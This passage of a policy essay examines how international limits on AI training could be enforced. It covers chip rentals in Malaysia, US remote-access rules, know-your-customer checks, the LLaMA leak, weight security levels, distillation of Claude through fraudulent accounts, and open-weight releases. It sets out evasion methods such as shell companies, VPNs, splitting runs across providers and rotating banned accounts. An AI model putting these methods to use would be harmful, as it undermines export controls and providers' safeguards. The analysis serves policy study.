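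Engineers can also carry training data abroad by hand instead of sending it over a network. Asia Times recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2025 about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. At eight chips a server, they had about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as INF Tech.

These arrangements were legal when journalists reported them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, Noah Tan wrote that a Chinese company could still legally rent the chips, even inside the United States. The American government may now take a harsher view of some past deals, since its new rule contains what Morrison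 Foerster called "contestable assertions" about their legal status. China had not agreed to any AI limit, so it had not broken a promise either.

### When a rental contract becomes a breach

Whether such a contract would violate an AI limit depends on how much computation the chips can do. A B200 performs up to about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of that speed is a reasonable assumption for a real run. The time a run takes is then:

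time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4)

If all of INF Tech's chips were as fast as B200s, the two contracts compare as follows.

| Size of training run | 2,300 chips (INF Tech) | 15,000 chips (Tencent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6 days | 21 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 56 days | 9 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 15 years | 2.3 years |

Under the strictest proposed ban, set at 10^24 FLOP, INF Tech could break the agreement within a week and Tencent within a day. Under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, INF Tech's contract would be harmless, and Tencent would have to devote every chip to one model for more than two years to break it. That is possible because Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity for five to seven years.

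These times assume that a company uses the whole cluster for one training run. Companies usually divide a cluster among many jobs, so training would usually take longer. Less precise arithmetic could roughly halve the times. Noah Tan judges that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, which is consistent with the bottom row of the table. However, a strict limit would also ban models well below the frontier.

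The threshold also determines how many customers a government would have to watch. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 310,000 hours of B200 time, which would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million at $3 to $5 an hour. Many start-ups could afford that. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost a thousand times as much, and a cloud company would know the identity of any customer able to pay for it.

### Four governments and one training run

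Up to four governments have some power over a rented training run, and one Malaysian case involves all four. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company owned by Megaspeed International of Singapore, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. American and Singaporean authorities have also investigated Megaspeed over the suspected diversion of chips to China, which is a separate matter from renting out chips that stay in Malaysia. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under American export law seriously.

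If an AI limit had been in force and Alibaba had used the chips to exceed it, each government could have pointed to another:

| Government | What gives it power | What it could do | Why it might blame another |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, the customer's home state | Alibaba's nationality | Order Alibaba to stop | Its inspectors cannot enter a building in Malaysia |
| Malaysia, the host state | The data centre is on its territory | Inspect the site or cut the power | The chips arrived legally, and only the cloud company knows who uses them |
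| Singapore, the cloud company's state | Megaspeed's registration there | Demand customer records | The run took place in another country |
| United States, the chip supplier's state | Conditions on the sale of chips | Refuse further chips | It cannot see what runs on chips it has already allowed abroad |

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysia had introduced export controls on American AI chips in 2025, but they covered moving the chips, not using them. The government was considering a law that would make applicants for new data centres disclose who would operate them, where,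 and with how many chips.

The American rule on remote access came out four days later, and Malaysia's position shifted quickly. On 18 November Johari said data centres should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His government was still asking Washington how the licences would apply to services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026), and it planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, and Malaysia said it would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them.

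In 12 days, Malaysia went from seeing no applicable law to telling its data centres to shut the company out, without passing a new one. A host state can evidently act fast when it knows which companies to act against and has a strong reason to please the government that supplies the chips. Finding an unnamed customer would be harder. Even the blacklist caused confusion, because one company it listed under Malaysia was an Indonesian subsidiary that Malaysian officials could not find in their records.

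If an AI limit covered only training on a state's own territory, China could comply while Chinese companies trained forbidden models in Johor, Malaysia. A limit that covered only a state's own nationals would let Malaysia host forbidden training by foreigners. An agreement would need to cover both territory and nationals, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would also need to count companies as nationals.

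Giving each of the four governments the job it is best placed to do would be better than making all four responsible for everything. Shared responsibility would formally close the gap, but each government might wait for another to act. The host state would keep the power to enter a data centre and stop a training run, and the home state would make its companies report large runs anywhere in the world. The cloud company's state would secure the customer records, and the chip supplier's state would allow sales only to buyers who accepted these terms. After a breach, a rival could then ask which government had neglected its job.

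### What China could do under its present laws

If China had joined such an agreement and wanted to stop a company from breaking it in Johor, its present laws would help only in part. The Irish Times reports that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so a company that adapts a model to a Chinese client's records has to do that training in China. But the first and largest stage of training uses mostly public text, so the restriction would not stop a company from doing that stage abroad.

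Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese firm can send its data abroad, train a model there and "import it back". GDS profits from this practice because it owns a quarter of an operator with sites in Johor, but the reported cases match his description.

China's new rules on outbound investment and on travel by technology workers might let officials stop engineers from taking a training method to Malaysia, but they do not cap how much computing a company may rent. China also controls foreign exchange, so its banks could flag large payments to foreign cloud providers, but a multinational can pay with money it earns abroad. Companies must register many public AI services before launching them in China. Regulators could ask at that point where a model was trained and on how many chips, though a company that kept the model for internal use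 would not have to answer.

China would likely need a new rule requiring companies and their foreign subsidiaries to get approval for any training run above the threshold, wherever the chips are. The largest firms would probably obey. When the United States agreed to sell H200 chips to China, Chinese authorities asked major technology companies to consider domestic chips first, which suggests that officials can influence computing decisions without a detailed law. Officials would have less influence over a start-up whose founders had moved abroad and registered a new company there.

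### Know-your-customer checks and how to evade them

Any of these governments would depend on the cloud company to know who its customers are. Banks have carried out know-your-customer checks for decades, and cloud providers can follow similar steps. The provider verifies the customer's identity, finds out who ultimately owns or controls it, asks what the computing is for, and watches for changes that do not fit the answers. The United States already requires such checks for some chips. Under its January 2026 rule on sales of the H200 to China, published in the Federal Register, the final recipient must use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

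Noah Tan describes several ways around the checks. A customer can hide its real owner behind anonymous shell companies and use virtual private networks to hide where it is connecting from. A developer can also split the work among several data centres so that each provider sees only a modest customer. Eight providers renting out 300 chips each would together supply more than INF Tech had. Training one model across distant sites is slower because the machines have to keep exchanging updates, but engineers have found ways to reduce that traffic.

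Providers could report all large rentals to one register, which would add them up by ultimate owner. That would expose a company that split its order among several providers under its own name. If the company instead rented through eight shell companies with different owners on paper, the register would show eight small customers, and somebody would have to investigate the owners. Shared engineers, payments from the same account or matching start dates might reveal that the customers were connected.

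Privacy also limits what providers look for. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means. Banks, hospitals and rival AI developers have good reasons to want that privacy. But a provider can use its billing records to rule out some customers. At the precision assumed above, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes more than 120,000 B200-hours even at full speed, so a customer who has bought fewer cannot have reached it without also renting elsewhere.

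Larger customers would need a closer look, because many of them never train models and use the chips only to answer users' questions. Training tends to keep thousands of chips at a steady high load for weeks, while the load from users rises and falls over the day. A provider can see this difference without reading the customer's data. A steady load is a reason to ask questions but not proof of training, since a customer could disguise the pattern or run both kinds of work together.

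### American attempts to close the gap

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to restrict foreign cloud access with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Asia Times. Eighteen allies could import advanced chips freely, while about 120 countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, needed licences or special authorisation. China, Russia and other countries in the third tier faced the strictest treatment. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect, saying it was too broad and hard to enforce.

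Members of Congress wanted to change the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use of controlled chips as an export. BIS could then require licences for it and penalise cloud companies that broke the rules. A first version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS acted in November.

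The bill would go further than BIS can on its own. A sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, so BIS has few ways to control who rents chips in American data centres. Noah Tan argues that blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. They have probably avoided renting in the United States so far because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily there.

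In June 2026 two members of the House, John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, proposed a narrower bill for those data centres. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), the then-untitled bill would require American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers were using their data centres to train AI models.

Nvidia also reportedly set its own condition, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. A provider's revenue share is a poor measure of how much computing it rents to Chinese customers. A provider with $2.5 billion in revenue could earn $1.2 billion of it from a single Chinese customer, the value of the whole Tencent deal, and still qualify.

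### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its own rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Apart from new licence requirements for chips going to five countries, its main purpose is to restrict remote access. The text by the Bureau of Industry and Security and the analysis by Morrison Foerster give these terms:

- **Customers.** The rule covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba are among them. Alibaba cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.
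- **Amount of computing.** It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked data centres working as one, provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".
- **Exporters and resellers.** They need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing that much computing to those customers.
- **Data centres.** They must investigate who owns and controls their customers. If a data centre begins serving covered customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else transfers the chips, needs a licence.
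- **Existing contracts.** A data centre that already provided this much computing has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- **Exemption.** Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, need no licence.

The rule does not ban every large rental, because BIS will judge applications case by case. It applies "wherever located", even to a transfer between two foreign companies or when the American chips are inside a server made elsewhere. The United States cannot easily send police to a data centre in Malaysia, but it can stop chip sales to the owner. Nvidia soon warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

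A chip's score in these units is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A B200 at the speed used above scores 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, so the limit of 12 million units is about 333 chips. INF Tech rented seven times that many and Tencent 45 times, and their providers would now need a licence to continue the services.

A Chinese company could still rent 330 chips without triggering the remote access requirement and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The American rule limits how much computing a customer can use at once, whereas the proposed treaties limit the total used to train one model. A cap on chips is easier to check because inspectors can count them, but developers can get around it by training for longer. Enforcing a low compute threshold through a cloud rule would also require counting chip-hours.

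Because the rule depends on what the parties know, careless sellers may seem able to avoid it by claiming ignorance. American export law partly prevents this by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and sellers cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. It would be harder to blame a data centre that was deceived by a convincing shell company. The headquarters test has a similar weakness, because a small developer can move its head office, as the start-up Manus did when it left China for Singapore.

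### Objections from cloud companies and host states

Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Cloud companies and the countries that host them have more to lose, because vetting customers costs money and drives some of them away. Noah Tan reports the argument that foreign data centres might therefore switch to Chinese chips. China has few chips to spare for export at present, which weakens this argument. A shared AI limit would weaken it further, because data centres using Chinese chips would face the same rule.

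Critics also expect retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals needed for many magnets. The two governments later suspended both measures. This danger arises when one country restricts another, so China would have no such reason to retaliate against checks it had agreed to. It might still object if American officials applied them more strictly to Chinese customers than to American ones.

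Concerns about the cost to host states are harder to answer. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new American restrictions. That is one anonymous person's guess. A property consultant in Johor said investors had become more selective but had not left. Data centres that mostly serve shops or social media may escape much of the damage.

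A strict AI limit could cost Malaysia more than the American rule does, because it would forbid large training runs for customers of every nationality. Some of the demand for rented chips would shift to uses that remained legal, such as answering users' questions, but host states would still want compensation for the business they lost. The ozone treaty's fund is a precedent for such payments. Without them, a host state would have a financial reason to inspect as little as its partners allowed.

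Host states also object to the United States deciding who may use machines on their soil. Noah Tan expects tighter cloud controls to worsen this friction, especially in Southeast Asia. An international agreement would answer much of the objection, because a host such as Malaysia would have consented to the rules and its own officials would enforce them. If a country stayed outside the agreement, the chip supplier's conditions would remain the main way to stop a forbidden training run there. The United States can impose such conditions only on chips that depend on American technology, so China would have to attach the same conditions to its own sales as Chinese chips become good enough to train large models and plentiful enough to export.

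## Leaked and openly released model weights

Rented chips stay in their data centre, but the weights of a model trained on them are a file that can be copied elsewhere, and anyone with a copy can use the model without asking the developer.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) occupies a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte, and a terabyte fits on a portable drive. Unlike selling a smuggled server, copying weights leaves the original in place. SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that somebody could steal and misuse weights without anyone noticing. Even a developer who notices cannot recall the copies, because the people who hold them can rename them, store them offline and make more.

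### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta let approved researchers download the models, as the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) noted in a letter to the company. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its best models on its own servers and let customers send them questions. To get LLaMA, researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence.

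A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the internet forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Users quickly put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Meta filed takedown requests, which can remove a file from a website that complies but not from private computers, and LLaMA stayed in circulation.

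Within two weeks of the leak, programmers had run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University had also trained it further on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a model that followed instructions. The project cost less than $600.

In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. They wrote that the company's vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The next month Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

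Meta's original plan was fragile because every approved researcher got a full copy. If each of *n* recipients independently leaks the file with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a thousand recipients who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, that is 63 per cent. To prevent the leak, the American government would have had to act before Meta sent out the first copies, by requiring much stricter vetting or making Meta keep the weights on its own servers, but no American law required either.

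### Leaks by insiders and theft by outsiders

Even a developer that shares weights with only a few customers can lose control of them. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, posted one of Mistral's older models online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company identify whose copy leaked, which may deter some people from leaking, but it cannot undo a leak.

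Courts can punish insiders once someone identifies them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had started copying files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software in 2022, and prosecutors charged him in 2024. The files did not include a trained model's weights.

A government could require developers to limit how many employees can copy the complete weights, have a second person approve each copy, and report leaks at once. These rules would also make theft by outsiders harder. But few companies can resist a foreign intelligence service alone, so the government would have to help by providing warnings and its own security experts. If a foreign state did steal a restricted model, the developer's home state would have breached the limits involuntarily, though rivals might suspect it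 of staging the theft.

Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, and a government would do better to judge developers by their security than by whether they have reported a theft.

### How well developers protect their weights

The usual scale for those defences comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was a co-author. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

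| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | up to $1 billion |

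Leading developers do not publicly state which security level they meet, as a speaker acknowledged in the talk *Security*, so outsiders rely on estimates and stated goals. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that targeted the company specifically. This puts its goal near SL3.

Security Level 5 (SL5) was probably still out of reach in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to achieve it, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, was only a first version of the requirements. Nevo also expects AI to help attackers with fewer resources, so defences that stop a criminal group today may not stop it in two years.

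The gap between SL3 and SL5 matters for an AI limit because rival states are the attackers with the most to gain from a restricted model. If a government let a developer keep a very dangerous model at SL3 and the model was stolen, the government would have trouble arguing that it had met its duty of due diligence.

Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain those methods, and a glimpse of a screen is enough to reveal some of them.

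### Imitating a model from its answers

A competitor can also gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, as the Stanford team did with Alpaca. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The current dispute is about companies that allegedly used false accounts to collect millions of a rival's answers.

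Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It then told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. By September, its estimate for Alibaba had risen to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved its traffic to another.

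On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies: the four above, plus StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the agencies' cautious wording that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them. Later that month, OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

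China rejects all of this. The Ministry of Commerce's July statement, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, argues that Chinese models come out too soon after the American ones for the accusation to be plausible, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry's September reply, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that helps developing countries catch up. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the ministry both denies the distillation and defends it as common practice.

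Chinese developers probably did distil American models on a large scale, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from the American government and from American companies that compete with the accused developers. However, an anonymous person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that account is right, Z.AI had been relying on distillation.

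A distilled model is also not a copy of the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distillation does not reproduce a model's full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic found that the original's safeguards against misuse do not carry over either.

Both the developer's government and the distiller's government could act against distillation. The developer's home state could require identity checks on large customers or restrict who may use the strongest models. Restricting access seems to work, since Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. Distillation is harder to detect on a public service. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation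 Attacks* (2026) cautions that a large company's ordinary use can look much the same. The American agencies also suggested subtly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

The Chinese government has an easier task, since it knows the names of the accused companies and can give them orders. If China had signed an agreement that banned distillation, knew about the campaigns and let them continue, the breach would count as deliberate cheating.

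A cap on training compute might not restrict distillation at all. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, training a model with 30 billion parameters on all of them once would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the strictest proposed cap on further training.

### Open releases in 2026

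Many developers release their weights on purpose. In late October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, a cheap model. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi series. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

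American companies have adopted such models widely. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into their use. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so a government could not find the users of a banned model by tracing payments.

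The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the Select Committee on the CCP, compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. The committees argue that AI models will be harder to trace than that equipment because users can rename them and build them into other products.

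Zhipu's newest open-weight model could reportedly build complete cyberattack tools without human help. An American developer rated it about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Keeping a model private may therefore delay public access to such capabilities by only a few months if another developer publishes an equally capable one.

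*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require an "AI bill of materials". If this list identified the models inside each product, it would also help a government enforce an AI limit. But the chairs are worried about dependence on China, and they call for a national effort to build American open-weight models. A government enforcing an AI limit would be no more able to recall a powerful American model than a Chinese one.

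Lawful release is the easiest of the four routes for a government to control, because the developer announces it publicly and usually wants to stay in business. Few governments have tried to control it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but it exempted published weights. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could stop future releases but would not affect the models already on foreign computers.

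### Which AI limits a release would break

Whether a release or leak violates an agreement depends on what the agreement limits:

| What the agreement limits | Does copying an existing model break it? | What it takes to break the limit with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a new training run | No | A copy is not enough; it takes a new run above the threshold |
| Further training of an existing model | No, until someone trains it past the cap | About 100 chips for two weeks |
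| Use of certain models | No, until someone runs it | Often a single server |
| Publishing or transferring weights | Yes | An internet connection |

A cap on new training runs would not have covered the LLaMA leak, because copying a finished model requires no training. Meta trained the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below even the strictest proposed ban, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, though the run would have needed approval.

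A cap on further training, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is much easier for outsiders to break once the weights are public. Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes about 31,000 B200 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for rented clusters, so a hundred chips would need 13 days and cost roughly $90,000 to $150,000 to rent. A government that only had to watch the developer while the weights were secret has to watch everyone who can rent a hundred chips after a release, including customers too small to trigger the American rule on remote access.

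Smaller changes would fall far below the cap. Training Alpaca took three hours on eight chips, which is less than a three-thousandth of 10^23 FLOP even if the chips ran at full speed. A cap low enough to cover projects of that size would apply to almost anyone with a server, and no inspectorate could enforce it.

Limits on use would be even harder to enforce. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of one server with eight B200 GPUs. The owner could run it in an office, and no one could tell from satellite images or electricity records what the server was doing.

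If a developer in a country outside the agreement releases a model, people in every member state can download it immediately, and their governments become responsible for enforcing the caps on further training and use. An agreement signed in 2027 also could not withdraw models already released, such as Kimi K3 and Large 4. Its limits on use would have to apply only to more capable models or ban models that thousands of people already have.

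### Duties before release

Governments can reverse some breaches. The Soviet Union agreed to remove its forbidden radar, and emissions of CFC-11 fell after China tightened enforcement. But fining a developer for losing a model doesn't undo the leak, because all the copies remain. Punishment can still make other developers more careful, though a leaker who stays anonymous escapes it.

An agreement would therefore have to impose its main duties before weights can be released or leaked. Governments could require stronger security for more dangerous models and inspect it before training begins, since the weights exist from the first day of a run. After a leak, the inspection records would help the home state show that it had met its duty. Governments could also require developers to get permission before publishing weights or sharing them with customers. The tests for that permission should cover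 both the version the developer plans to publish and what other people could make of it with modest further training.

Review before release will delay some harmless models, and officials may be too cautious because people will blame them for a dangerous release but rarely for delaying a useful model. But a government can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, while it cannot undo a release it mistakenly allowed. For the most capable models, that difference justifies some unnecessary delay.

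### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few large companies. Meta said it released LLaMA to researchers partly so that they could help make such models more robust. Outside scientists can examine a model's internal workings only if they have the weights. Users also gain privacy and independence. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China. When the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, Anthropic disabled its models worldwide. A business with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it.

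Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the start-ups' argument that a ban would make American companies less competitive is plausible because so many of those companies use the models. Open weights also limit the power of governments and large developers. If only approved companies may hold strong models, those companies and the officials who approve them decide who can use AI and for what.

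The usual reply is that most of these benefits do not depend on publishing the most dangerous models. Airbnb's assistant and most academic research could use models well below the frontier, which an agreement could leave unrestricted. Scientists could study the riskiest models inside a secure facility, but needing permission from the developer or the government would make them less independent. This reply is convincing for customer service but less so for defence against cyberattacks, because a bank may need a model as strong as the attacker's.

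The concern about concentrated power is harder to address, because any rule against publishing the strongest models leaves their developers in control of them. An agreement could reduce this problem by giving outside researchers and smaller countries a right to use restricted models on the developers' servers. It could also allow publication once defenders have had time to prepare. The waiting period would have to apply to developers in every member state; otherwise, one developer could end it for the rest by publishing first.

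## Private AI developers with ties to the state

A government could secretly back a developer that trains or releases a forbidden model, then blame the company for the breach. Private firms build most frontier models, so the excuse would be easy to believe. Rivals would point to every contract and investment that linked the firm to the state. But both China and the United States have such links with companies that also act on their own, so links that make deliberate cheating possible don't prove that it happened.

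### China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian firms and the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defence planning, mainly so that the military could draw on civilian technology. In 2017 Xi set up a central commission to run the policy and became its chair. Officials now use the term less in public, but the goals seem unchanged.

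The state's most ordinary tool is procurement. Reforms over the past decade have let civilian firms compete for military work that once went almost entirely to state arms makers. State funds also buy shares, and even a small stake can bring influence. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese AI developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's cabinet has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If an AI limit later banned some open releases, a firm that still published a banned model would be doing what the state had until recently encouraged.

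The Chinese Communist Party has its own people inside companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any firm with at least three Party members, and by the Party's own count nearly three-quarters of private firms had one by the end of 2017. In state companies, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private firms, its formal role is to promote Party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, but its real influence varies widely. A Party committee could pass on a secret order to train a forbidden model. It could also help Beijing enforce a limit, because its members might notice a large hidden training run before an outside inspector did.

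Foreign critics cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 more often than any other law. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. A Chinese firm would find it very hard to refuse a request for this support or to tell anyone about it. But the duty covers only intelligence work, and its existence is not evidence that the state has made such a request.

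Analysts disagree about how far military-civil fusion reaches in practice. In Defense One (2021), the China specialists Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that the first Trump administration's "oft-hyperbolic" warnings had created myths about the policy. For example, the administration had tried to ban TikTok partly as an active participant in military-civil fusion, but offered scant evidence of harm. Kania and Laskai still called the concerns legitimate, because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the policy was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy, especially in fields such as AI. These positions are compatible, because a policy can matter a great deal to the military even if most private firms have little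 to do with it.

### Who wins China's military AI contracts

Contract records offer one way to check for ties to the state. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. To identify these notices, they searched for keywords and separately had a language model judge each notice, then read the notices themselves when the two methods disagreed. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones and virtual-reality training as well as language models.

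In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them mainly by how each described its ownership on its website.

| Type of supplier | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
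| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

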